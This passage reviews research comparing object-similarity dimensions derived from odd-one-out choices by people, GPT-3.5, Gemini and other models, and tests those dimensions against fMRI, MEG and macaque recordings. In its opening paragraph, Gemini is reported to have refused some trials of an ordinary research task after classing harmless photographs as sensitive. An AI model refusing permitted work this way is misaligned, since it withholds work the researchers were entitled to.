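GPT-3.5 received each object's name with a short description from a dictionary or encyclopedia, and had to pick the odd one out before explaining its choice. Gemini saw three photographs side by side. Its instructions, similar to those given to people, were to focus on the object, use any strategy, and make a best guess about anything unfamiliar. In some trials Gemini refused to answer because it classed a picture as sensitive, so the team replaced the image.

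The team then fitted SPoSE to each model's choices, starting from 100 dimensions. They dropped near-duplicates and kept the 66 dimensions with the largest total loadings. They chose 66 to match the number of human dimensions, so the equal counts are not a finding, although predictions had stopped improving at about 60 dimensions for both models and for people.

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
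| Own held-out choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the range from guessing to the ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Correlation with measured similarities of 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects assigned to the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that are easy to name | 60 | 57 | 62 |

The first four rows show how well each embedding reproduces the choices of the system it came from. Du and colleagues write that Gemini "predicted individual choices at 85.9% of the noise ceiling". This refers to Gemini's own choices, not people's, and the percentage includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

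The team compared the models with people by correlating similarity matrices for the 48 objects. GPT-3.5 and Gemini matched people more closely than the networks trained only on images did. Notable differences from people remained in a small test on 2,171 triplets that compared GPT-3.5 with the first version of GPT-4, also from 2023.

The team estimated the noise ceilings by repeating 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At that setting, a model should give almost the same answer every time, so the ceiling should be close to 100%. A ceiling of 65% suggests that something varied between repetitions, perhaps the order of the objects.

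McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, found that GPT-3.5 strongly favoured certain positions in the list of three objects, whereas people chose the three positions about equally often. They therefore asked about each triplet in all six possible orders and took the most common answer. However, they report 4.39 million responses for 1.46 million triplets, or three per triplet, so the exact procedure is unclear. When each triplet is shown in only one random order, a preference for certain positions adds noise to the choices and can hide weak dimensions.

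Du and colleagues also checked whether SPoSE produces nameable dimensions from any input. They gave every object 1,000 random numbers, computed choices from these and fitted an embedding to the choices, but its dimensions had no recognisable themes. The names for the models' dimensions therefore reflect something in the models' choices. However, the people who chose the names were members of the research team and saw only the top 12 images for each dimension.

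### How closely the dimensions match

Of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. The matching dimensions include animals, food, clothing, weapons, vehicles and electronics.

A correlation of 0.4 is a lenient threshold. In the earlier example, where two systems each apply a property to 200 objects, they would agree on only about 93. The team also counted 38 dimensions as shared by GPT-3.5, Gemini and people, using a threshold of 0.2. At that correlation, the two systems in the example would agree on about 57 objects, well above the 22 expected by chance, but few people would say they were applying the same property.

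However, some low correlations come from splitting dimensions. GPT-3.5 has separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, for fruit and vegetables, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. Gemini splits the human dimension for fluids into one for drinks and one for containers. It also has an insect dimension that combines parts of the human "animal-related" and "disgusting" dimensions. As with VGG-16, these splits and merges don't necessarily mean that the systems differ in which objects they treat as similar.

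Instability also limits the matches with human dimensions, because a dimension that barely reappears when SPoSE is refitted can't be expected to match a human one. When the team refitted SPoSE from 20 random starts, 37 of GPT-3.5's dimensions had reproducibility scores above 0.90, and the lowest score was just above 0.51. Gemini's dimensions were less stable, with 31 above 0.80 and one at 0.22.

McKnight and Fyshe got similar results with a different procedure. They gave GPT-3.5 the names of the objects without descriptions and obtained 39 dimensions large enough to label. More than half of these correlated above 0.5 with a human dimension that had a similar label.

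### The missing colours

The human embedding has dimensions for white, red, black, sand-coloured, green, yellow and orange things. None of GPT-3.5's 66 labels includes a colour. Texture and shape are weaker in GPT-3.5 than in people, but it does have dimensions labelled grainy, fluffy, spiny, flat and rod-like. Some of these may represent kinds of thing rather than texture or shape. When the team had a multimodal model name the "grainy" dimension, the result was "raw materials".

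Gemini has more visual dimensions, including ones for roundness, fine patterns and many small things together. It also has a "colourful" dimension and a mixed one for green plants, but none for red or black. Both models therefore give appearance less weight than people do, whereas image classifiers give it more.

Other studies of text-only models had similar results. The human dimensions that McKnight and Fyshe's GPT-3.5 embeddings captured worst included red, colourful, and wood or brown. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human ratings of about 4,400 words and found that the models did much worse on features tied to the senses and movement.

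GPT-3.5 lacks colour dimensions, but Stoinski and colleagues also found none when people chose among nouns instead of photographs. The human embedding based on nouns is therefore the fairer comparison for a text-only model, and the model's lack of vision can't explain why a colour dimension is missing from both embeddings.

The descriptions probably contributed too. The THINGS definition of a cupcake is "small cake baked in a muffin tin", which gives the kind of object but not its colour. Du and colleagues replaced the definitions with captions that another model wrote from the photographs. When they computed choices from Llama 3.1's activations for these captions, dimensions for colour, texture and spatial arrangement appeared. The correlation with people rose only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.53.

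GPT-3.5 also seems to have more information about colour than it uses. In one triplet, people chose by redness and GPT-3.5 by whether things were protective. When the team told it to focus on "red" or colour, it made the same choice as people. This is only one example, and the instruction nearly gives away the criterion, but the result fits the distinction between containing a property and giving it weight. Gemini's missing colours are harder to explain, because it saw the same kind of photographs as people.

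### Replacing human answers with a model's

McKnight and Fyshe tested whether model answers, which are cheap, could substitute for human ones. They paid $722 for the model answers and fitted embeddings to different mixtures of human and model answers. They then correlated the resulting similarities with those from a separate set of human choices.

GPT-3.5's answers alone gave a correlation of 0.44, while an eighth of the human dataset, about 180,000 choices, gave 0.85 alone. Adding GPT-3.5's answers to the human data made the result worse at every proportion tested, so a study that can collect 180,000 human choices is better off without them. The model's answers could still be useful to someone with far fewer human choices.

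Some online workers now use language models to do their tasks, which could contaminate future human data. Replacing a quarter of the human choices with GPT-3.5's lowered the correlation by less than 10%, so moderate contamination would do limited harm to the overall similarities. It could do more harm to particular dimensions, especially those for colour.

### Which models are closest to people

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models, from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, on 128 THINGS concepts. In a slightly different task, each model read the names of three objects and chose which of two was more similar to the third. Each model made 35,000 choices, and the team fitted 30 dimensions to them.

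These dimensions can take negative values and have no sparsity penalty, so they aren't meant to be named. To compare a model with people, the team rotated, scaled and shifted the model's embedding to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured the share of the human variance it explained (*R*²). Because any rotation is allowed, a model can score well by arranging objects as people do, even if none of its individual dimensions resembles a human one such as "metallic".

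Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of closeness to people. Models with wider internal layers and those that accept longer inputs were also closer to people. The number of parameters correlated with closeness (0.45) but did not significantly improve the prediction once the team accounted for the other features. Training on images gave no advantage, and its estimated effect was slightly negative after adjustment. However, the set included few multimodal models, and image training is unlikely to help much on a task presented in words.

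Successive versions of the same model provide a more direct test of later training, and the results are less uniform.

| Model | Before later training | After training on example answers | After training on preferences | After training on checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 13B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

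All three ended higher than they started, but two of them dropped along the way.

Instruction tuning could help by changing how a model organises objects, or merely by making it better at answering the question. A model that often fails to follow the instructions makes partly random choices, so its embedding will fit the human one badly however well it represents objects. Du and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing each correlation by a measure of how consistent the model and the people were. Doing the same for the 77 models would help separate the two explanations.

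More capable models don't always match people's similarity choices better. Studdiford and colleagues found that several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, despite much lower scores on standard benchmarks. GPT-5.4 is the only 2026 model tested on similarity choices in any of these studies, and none of them fitted nameable dimensions to its choices, so the missing colours may well be specific to older systems.

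### Training a model on the human dimensions

In October 2026, E and colleagues tried to make multimodal models choose for human reasons as well as make human choices. Their method has three steps:

1. For a triplet that a person judged, use the removal test to find which of the 66 human dimensions changes the probability of the person's choice most.
2. Give a language model the name of this dimension and descriptions of the objects, and have it write a rationale for the choice.
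3. Train a multimodal model to look at the three pictures and write the rationale, followed by the choice.

They used 80,000 triplets for training, about 2% of those available, and mixed in roughly 229,000 ordinary image tasks so that the models would keep their other skills. All the trained models date from 2025. The table shows how often these models' choices matched people's on triplets left out of training.

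| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | not reported | 56.6% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | not reported | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Training helped every model, but it improved the largest by less than one percentage point over step-by-step reasoning. The older Qwen2.5-VL did about as well without training as the Qwen3-VL models did with it, although its test used a smaller set of triplets. The best result, 59.3%, is well below the 64% that SPoSE predicts. For Qwen2.5-VL, training also raised the correlation with human similarities among 48 objects from 0.73 to 0.81.

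Including the dimensions in the prompt, without training, didn't improve accuracy. Qwen3-VL 4B's accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0% when the prompt named the most influential human dimension, and was 52.7% when the prompt offered all 66. Training with rationales from a different language model led to almost the same accuracy as training with the original rationales, 56.5%. The trained Qwen3-VL models gained 3 to 4 points on one general benchmark, but the largest lost almost 4 on another.

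Many of the rationales were poor. An independent model judged that 93% used the assigned dimension, but only 73% were factually correct, 70% logically supported the choice, and 55% avoided a forced connection. E and colleagues argue that even a clumsy rationale directs the model towards a criterion that people actually use.

Some of these problems may arise because they select the dimension whose removal changes the probability of the choice most, whether it raises or lowers it. In the earlier triplet of a cat, a lobster and a fire engine, someone might match by colour and leave out the cat. The embedding gives that choice a probability of 0.27. Removing the red dimension lowers it to 0.08, but removing the animal dimension raises it to 0.69, which is the larger change. They would therefore select "animal-related" and ask for a rationale that explains a choice based on redness. This can happen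 when the embedding mispredicts the human choice, as it does for about 36% of triplets. Selecting the dimension whose removal lowers the probability most would avoid this problem.

The main comparisons also lack a model trained on the same 80,000 choices without rationales. E and colleagues instead use Centaur, a language model trained on many psychology experiments, to represent learning from behaviour alone. Centaur matched 52.0% of the choices, but it differs from the trained models in size, architecture and training data. Without a model trained on the same choices alone, or one trained with rationales about randomly chosen dimensions, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the human dimensions and how much from training on the task.

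### How much the prompt decides

The same table contains the best evidence that prompts alter choices. Qwen3-VL 30B matched people on 37% of triplets when it answered immediately, barely better than guessing, and on 55% when it reasoned first. Embeddings fitted to these two sets of answers would presumably differ greatly, even though the model and pictures are the same. Du and colleagues considered the effect of wording negligible for their conclusions, but they used one main prompt for each model.

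Results depend on the task as well as the wording. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used three psychological tasks to measure how people and a version of GPT-3 organise concepts. People's answers gave similar structures across tasks, cultures and languages. GPT-3's structure resembled the human one fairly well in each task, but it varied more between tasks than people's did. Later models, such as GPT-3.5, may be more consistent.

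If a dimension appears with only one prompt, it may reflect the prompt more than the model. Researchers should therefore present the items in every order, use several wordings, fit an embedding to the answers from each wording, and keep the dimensions that reappear. But consistent answers aren't necessarily human-like. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a conference abstract, GPT-4o (from 2024) judged triplets of material images so consistently that six dimensions accounted for its choices, yet it agreed with people on only 47% of triplets.

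### Memorised data and word associations

The human choices and the names of the dimensions are public, so they may be in a model's training data. GPT-3.5 probably wasn't reproducing them from memory, because the data consist of millions of rows of object numbers, and a model that had learned the published list of dimensions should have produced "red" and "black". Newer models have had more opportunity to learn about the dataset, so the safest test uses new objects and photographs. Testing on new objects also matters for E and colleagues' result, because their held-out triplets contain the same objects as the training triplets.

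A language model's choices might also just reflect which words occur together. Studdiford and colleagues tested fastText, a word embedding based largely on which words appear near each other. It can't follow instructions or reason, and it is far smaller than most of the language models. It still came notably close to the human embedding, so a high score on this measure doesn't require much more than word statistics.

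Triplets in which association and shared properties lead to different answers would be more informative. Given a dog, a wolf and a bone, a system that relies on word associations might choose the wolf as the odd one out, while one that compares properties would choose the bone. This test would still require human answers for comparison, because people sometimes group things by association too.

### Similar dimensions, different processes

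McKnight and Fyshe warn against inferring that GPT-3.5 uses its dimensions as people use theirs. The dimensions summarise many choices, and different processes can produce the same summary. GPT-3.5's own explanations don't show whether it does, because it wrote each one after giving its answer.

In two examples, Du and colleagues also removed the most influential dimension from the fitted embeddings, without changing the models themselves. Removing "protective" did not change the predicted choice for GPT-3.5, but a different dimension became the most influential. Removing "plant-related/green" changed the predicted choice for Gemini from a downspout to limes.

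The models that E and colleagues trained allow a more direct test because they produce the rationale before the choice. Researchers could replace a rationale about colour with one about function and see whether the choice changes to match. If it doesn't, the model is probably choosing on some other basis.

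## Testing the dimensions against brain recordings

Odd-one-out choices might depend on properties that matter little in ordinary seeing. Brain recordings can test this, because people in a scanner look at one picture at a time and don't compare it with others. If dimensions derived from the choices also predict how the brain responds to new pictures, they are unlikely to be just a product of the task.

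Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in each one. It shows where a response occurs but is too slow to show exactly when. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields of active neurons. It tracks the response millisecond by millisecond but locates it much less precisely.

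### Predicting a response from the dimensions

The fMRI test has four steps:

1. Give every picture shown in the scanner its values on the human dimensions.
2. For each voxel, find the weighted sum of these values that best fits its responses to most of the pictures.
3. Use the weights to predict the voxel's responses to the remaining pictures.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual responses.

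With 66 dimensions, the predicted response of voxel *v* to picture *i* is

$$\hat{r}_{vi} = b_v + \sum_{f=1}^{66} w_{vf}\,x_{if}$$

where *x<sub>if</sub>* is the picture's value on dimension *f*, *w<sub>vf</sub>* is the voxel's weight for that dimension, and *b<sub>v</sub>* is its baseline response. Suppose a voxel has a weight of 2 on a head-related dimension and 0 on all the others. A close-up of a dog's face with a value of 1.5 on that dimension should raise its response by 3 units. Researchers call this an encoding model, and they call a voxel's list of weights its tuning.

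The response to a single picture is very noisy, so researchers usually divide the explained variance by a noise ceiling, which they estimate from pictures that the participant saw repeatedly. If 5% of the total variance in a voxel's responses is repeatable and the model explains 1% of the total, the corrected score is 20%. Corrected scores are fairer for comparing brain regions, but they can make a model seem better at predicting single responses than it is.

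The first step requires every picture's values on the dimensions, but people judged only one photograph of each object. If they judged a red apple, its value on the red dimension would be wrong for a picture of a green apple shown in the scanner. DimPred solves this by predicting each picture's values from a neural network's activations. Its developers tested it on fMRI data from three people, using 49 dimensions. Separate values for each picture predicted brain responses better than one set of values for all pictures of an object. The improvement appeared across the visual system, including regions that process whole objects.

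The brain's response therefore depends on the particular picture as well as the kind of object. But the new values come from CLIP, so they may include visual information that people didn't use when making their choices. A useful control would predict the responses from the same number of random combinations of CLIP's activations.

### Where the dimensions predict responses

Oliver Contier, Chris Baker and Martin Hebart carried out the main fMRI study, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (2024). Three participants each saw 8,740 photographs over 12 sessions. These were 12 photographs of each of 720 THINGS objects and 100 others that appeared in every session to measure reliability. Each photograph appeared for half a second. The team fitted the weights to 11 sessions and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this until they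 had tested on every session.

The 66 dimensions best predicted responses on the side and underside of the back of the brain, where earlier research had located object recognition. They also predicted responses in some frontal regions and in early visual cortex, which processes features such as edges and colours. Earlier studies that correlated whole similarity matrices had found that brain activity matched perceived similarity mainly in the higher-level regions. The results probably differ because a similarity matrix combines all the dimensions. A region that responds to only a few visual dimensions would correlate weakly with the whole matrix, but an encoding model can give those dimensions large weights.

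The weights for single dimensions matched many known features of the visual system:

| Dimension | Where it was associated with responses |
|---|---|
| Head-related | Face-selective areas |
| Body-part-related | Body-selective area |
| House- and furnishing-related | Scene-selective areas |
| Food-related | Areas beside the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain |
| Tool-related, handheld or elongated | Middle temporal gyrus |
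| Repetitive or spiky | Early visual cortex |

The maps also separated properties that a category label would combine. The "animal-related" dimension had responses in face and body areas that a dimension for bugs and other small, disgusting animals lacked. Most of the maps were similar in all three participants, and Contier and colleagues found much the same maps in an independent dataset with different people and pictures.

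In the Max Planck Society press release *People think in many dimensions at a time*, Contier gives the example of a participant looking at a rocket. According to Contier, brain activity showed that the visual system recognised the rocket as a vehicle and also registered that it was grey and elongated, could fly and had to do with fire. The weights show only that, across thousands of pictures, responses vary with the pictures' values on such dimensions, which doesn't establish that the participant's visual system registered each of these properties when the rocket appeared.

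### Dimensions against categories

Many neuroscientists have described high-level visual cortex as a system for sorting objects into categories. To compare this account with their own, Contier and colleagues built a second encoding model from 52 yes-or-no labels. Fifty were categories such as animal, clothing and vehicle, and the other two marked pictures with human faces or body parts. For each category, the team then picked the dimension that best identified its members. Some dimensions were the best choice for several categories, so the team ended up with only 30. The smaller number put the dimensions at a disadvantage, as the team intended.

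They divided the explained variance into a part that both models explained and parts that only one did. In the higher-level areas, the median shared part was 19%, after correction for noise. The dimensions alone explained another 10%, and the categories alone explained 2%. In early visual areas, the shared part was 4% and the dimensions alone explained 8%. Category labels therefore add very little to a model that already contains the dimensions.

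However, the comparison isn't quite fair to categories. The dimension model had separate values for every photograph, so it could distinguish a red apple from a green one, while the category labels were mostly the same for all photographs of an object. Some of the dimensions' advantage must come from this difference, particularly in early visual cortex, where responses depend heavily on colour and texture. A better comparison would give both models one value per object, or graded values for each photograph. The result shows that 52 labels are too coarse to describe the responses, but it is weaker evidence that continuous dimensions are better than graded categories.

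### Areas for faces, bodies and places

Some areas of visual cortex respond much more strongly to one category, such as faces, bodies or scenes, than to others. The best known is the fusiform face area. One view is that each area does a specialised job. Another is that the whole of visual cortex represents many properties at once, and a few of them dominate in these areas.

Contier and colleagues support the second view with a measure of how few dimensions a voxel responds to. They set negative weights to zero and computed

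$$s = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_f |w_f| \Big/ \sqrt{\sum_f w_f^2}}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

with *n* = 66. The score is 1 if only one weight is above zero and 0 if all the weights are equal. A voxel with equal weights on 4 dimensions and none on the rest scores 0.86, and one with equal weights on 33 scores 0.33.

Tuning was sparsest in the face and body areas, while voxels in early visual cortex responded to many dimensions. The face and body areas also had similar tuning, except in how strongly they responded to the head-related dimension. The team searched for other sparsely tuned areas and found two less familiar regions. One is in front of the fusiform face area, and the pictures that best matched its tuning were of animal faces. The other is in a part of frontal cortex associated with reward, and the pictures that best matched its tuning were of sweet food.

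Contier and colleagues conclude that category selectivity is a special case of a more general organisation. Leonard van Dyck, Hebart and Katharina Dobs later reached a similar conclusion in a study of tuning in category-selective areas. *How Our Brain Is Both Specialized and Flexible* (2026), a report from the German research centre CMBB about the study, describes specialised regions and a shared processing system as two aspects of the same multidimensional organisation.

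The sparseness result is compatible with both views, though. The 66 dimensions include ones for heads and body parts, so an area that processed only faces would also have sparse tuning. Sparseness was less consistent in scene areas and largely absent in areas for written text, and THINGS was designed to exclude both text and scenes without a main object. An area may therefore look sparse only if the embedding has a dimension that matches it.

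Damage to some of these areas can also impair the recognition of particular kinds of thing, such as faces. The same dimensions describe the areas' responses well, but describing responses can't rule out that an area has a specialised function.

### When the dimensions appear

Teichmann, Hebart and Baker (2026) used MEG to study the timing of brain responses in *Dynamic Representation of Multidimensional Object Properties in the Human Brain*. Four participants saw 27,048 images, each for half a second. Their task was to spot artificial pictures of objects that don't exist, so they had no reason to think about similarity. The analysis used the 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects.

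The main analysis reversed the direction of the fMRI one, using a regression at each moment to predict a picture's value on one dimension from the signals at all 271 sensors. The team fitted the regression to 11 sessions, then correlated the predicted and actual values in the twelfth. A correlation above chance means that the signals at that moment contain information related to the dimension.

This information appeared about 80 milliseconds after the picture did. By 100 milliseconds, 56 of the 66 dimensions were detectable in at least three participants, and by 150 milliseconds, 65 were. The average correlation across all dimensions peaked at around 300 milliseconds.

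The team then compared the shapes of the time courses and grouped similar ones. They found two broad types:

| | Early type | Late type |
|---|---|---|
| Main peak | About 125 ms | About 300 ms |
| When the picture disappears | Often a second peak | Usually no clear peak |
| Sensors involved | Mostly at the back of the head | More widely spread |
| Examples | Red, green, thin or flat | Farm-related, flying-related, body- or people-related |

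The early dimensions were mainly visual and the late ones more conceptual. Most of the 66 dimensions were of the late type. This division independently supports the distinction between visual and semantic dimensions, which otherwise rests largely on raters' judgments. But the sequence isn't strict, since most conceptual dimensions were already detectable by 150 milliseconds.

*Multidimensional dynamics of object representations in the human visual system*, a 2026 preprint, reports that the number of dimensions along which brain responses distinguish pictures peaks within 100 milliseconds and then gradually falls. The properties people use in their choices are therefore easiest to detect after this number has fallen from its peak.

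Teichmann and colleagues also fitted the regression to one participant and tested it on another. The early peaks transferred well, but for most dimensions the later response did not transfer as well, with a marked drop at about 200 milliseconds. Visually uniform dimensions such as white transferred well throughout. The team suggests that conceptual representations differ more from person to person than visual ones.

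Another possible explanation is anatomy. Two people can have the same response in corresponding parts of the brain and still produce different patterns at the sensors, because their brains fold differently. The later responses were more widespread, so these differences may have affected them more. Aligning the participants' sensor patterns with a separate set of pictures before the test would help distinguish the two explanations.

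### Human and macaque object spaces

Electrodes inside macaques' brains give researchers much more precise measurements than fMRI, although macaques can't tell us what they think a dimension means. Many electrode studies focus on inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that processes objects.

Human and macaque IT have much in common. *Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey* (2008) compared the two species' responses to the same pictures and found matching clusters by category. Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) compared macaque recordings with human fMRI responses to 700 natural scenes and found detailed correspondences between brain regions.

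*Mapping object space dimensions* describes an influential 2020 model of macaque IT with two axes, one from animate to inanimate and one from stubby to spiky. A 2023 human fMRI study used pictures chosen to separate category, animacy and aspect ratio. Category and animacy explained most of the organisation, and aspect ratio mattered little in object-selective regions. The main axes may therefore differ between species, but the studies also used different pictures. In everyday photographs, shape is related to category. Many long, thin objects are tools, for example, so a shape axis can partly reflect what the objects are.

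Macaque recordings also provide a test of the dimensions that neural networks share. In their study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues used each network's 50 dimensions to predict IT responses in two macaques viewing THINGS photographs. Networks whose dimensions recur more consistently in other networks (higher average universality) predicted the responses better. Across networks, average universality and prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.74, so differences in universality account for about 55% of the variation in accuracy (0.74² ≈ 0.55).

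The more universal half of each network's dimensions also predicted IT better than the other half. The correlation across networks remained after the team adjusted for how strongly the dimensions grouped pictures by object, so basic categories don't fully explain it. Further training on human similarity judgments improved predictions of both IT and human choices.

Many of the 162 networks share an architecture or training data, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The Taskonomy networks, for example, have low universality, and if they also predicted IT badly, they would strengthen the correlation as a group. As with human choices, the comparison between two halves of the same network is more convincing than the correlation across networks.

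### Which dimensions need culture or language

Monkeys have no language and little experience of human culture, so they can help show which properties a visual system can learn from images alone. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on a recent experiment with monkeys, explains why the important test is how a learner treats new cases. Suppose a monkey learns to put a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. It could be separating birds from fish, or animals that fly from animals that swim. Testing the monkey with a penguin would distinguish these rules, because a penguin belongs with the flamingo under the first and with the tuna under the second.

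In the experiment, three macaques dragged pictures on a touchscreen into one of two boxes and received juice for correct answers. They learned to separate animate from inanimate things, natural from artificial objects, and mammals from other animals. With new THINGS photographs, they were right 75% to 93% of the time, including on kinds of objects they had not seen in training. They also learned to separate big objects from small ones.

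The monkeys struggled with two rules. When they had to separate fire-related objects, such as lighters and fire extinguishers, from water-related ones, such as taps and bathtubs, they were right on only 46% to 64% of new pictures. When they had to separate objects from Western and Eastern cultures, they did no better than guessing. People found both rules easy. Networks trained only on images also did poorly on these rules, while CLIP, which learned from captions too, did better than chance on both. Wang concludes that the monkeys behaved more like the image-only networks than like people.

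Monkeys can learn a distinction similar to the human dimensions for animals and artificial things, so learning it requires neither language nor culture. Dimensions such as "fire-related" and "valuable" probably depend more on knowledge. But the experiment can't separate the effects of language from those of ordinary experience. The monkeys lived in a laboratory, and a person who had never used a lighter or a bathtub might struggle too. Learning a rule to get juice also doesn't show that monkeys would use it spontaneously to judge similarity.

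The human recordings provide weak evidence for the same conclusion. Contier and colleagues list "feminine (stereotypical)", "hobby-related" and "foot/walking-related" as examples of dimensions whose fMRI maps did not replicate well across participants. Teichmann and colleagues left "fire-related", "masculine (stereotypical)" and "yellow" out of their grouping because the MEG signal was too weak. Several of these dimensions depend on cultural knowledge, and different people may well associate different objects with femininity or hobbies. But yellow and walking don't fit this pattern, and a dimension can also give a weak signal because few pictures score high on it.

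### Whether the brain uses these axes

As with DimPred, good predictions don't show that the brain divides objects into the same properties as the embedding. For example, if a voxel's response is 2 × head-related + 1 × body-part-related, it is also 1.5 × their sum + 0.5 × their difference, so replacing the two dimensions with their sum and difference leaves the predictions unchanged. Contier and colleagues measured accuracy with ordinary regression, so any 66 mixtures of the dimensions that preserve all the information would have scored equally well. Consistent maps across participants don't show that the properties are the same either, because mixtures of consistent maps are also consistent.

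Sparse tuning could provide better evidence, since it depends on the choice of axes. A voxel that responds only to the head-related dimension would have several non-zero weights if that dimension were spread across several mixtures. Contier and colleagues compared sparseness between regions, not between sets of axes. To test the axes, researchers could rotate the dimensions at random many times and check whether the original dimensions give sparser tuning than almost all the rotated ones. The original dimensions would be most likely to pass this test in face and body areas. There is little reason to expect them to pass in early visual cortex, where tuning is mixed.

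Correlations between dimensions also cause a problem, which differs between the two kinds of analysis. The fMRI model fits all the dimensions together, so the contributions of correlated dimensions are hard to separate. If two dimensions correlate at 0.9, the uncertainty of each weight is about 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated, so a map for just one of them may be unreliable.

The MEG analysis predicts each dimension separately, so the same signal can count as evidence for several correlated dimensions. Suppose predictions from the sensors correlate at 0.2 with greenness, and greenness correlates at 0.6 with being a plant. The same predictions would then correlate at 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6) with the plant dimension, even if the signal contained nothing else about plants. This may be why "plant-related" has an early peak like those of the colours. A researcher could check by removing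 the part of the plant dimension that colour predicts and repeating the analysis.

Du and colleagues found that the embeddings of language and multimodal models aligned strongly with activity in brain areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes. This shows that the embeddings separate objects in ways related to those areas' responses, but not that the models and the brain use the same axes.

All these studies also recorded from very few individuals: three people with fMRI, four with MEG and two macaques. With thousands of pictures per person, each person's data can be analyzed reliably on its own, and an effect that appears in everyone is probably common. But samples this small can't show how much the effects vary in the population. Several of the fMRI results also aren't independent, because Contier and colleagues, the developers of DimPred and *Feature-based principles of category selectivity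 in human visual cortex* all used the same three THINGS participants. A peculiarity of those three could affect all these results.

The dimensions came from the pooled odd-one-out choices of thousands of people other than those scanned. Teichmann, Hebart and Baker (2025), in the preprint of the MEG study, acknowledge that pooled choices may favour properties that most people use to judge similarity. This could also be part of the reason conceptual dimensions transferred less well between participants. Researchers could collect odd-one-out choices from the people they scan to test whether someone who gives more weight to colour also has a stronger brain response to it.

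Finally, researchers can predict a brain response from a property even if the brain doesn't use that response to judge similarity. To test whether it does, they need to change brain activity and measure the effect on people's choices. If disturbing a food-selective area changed choices on triplets that depend on the food dimension, but not on those that depend on being metallic, that would be much stronger evidence that people use the food dimension.
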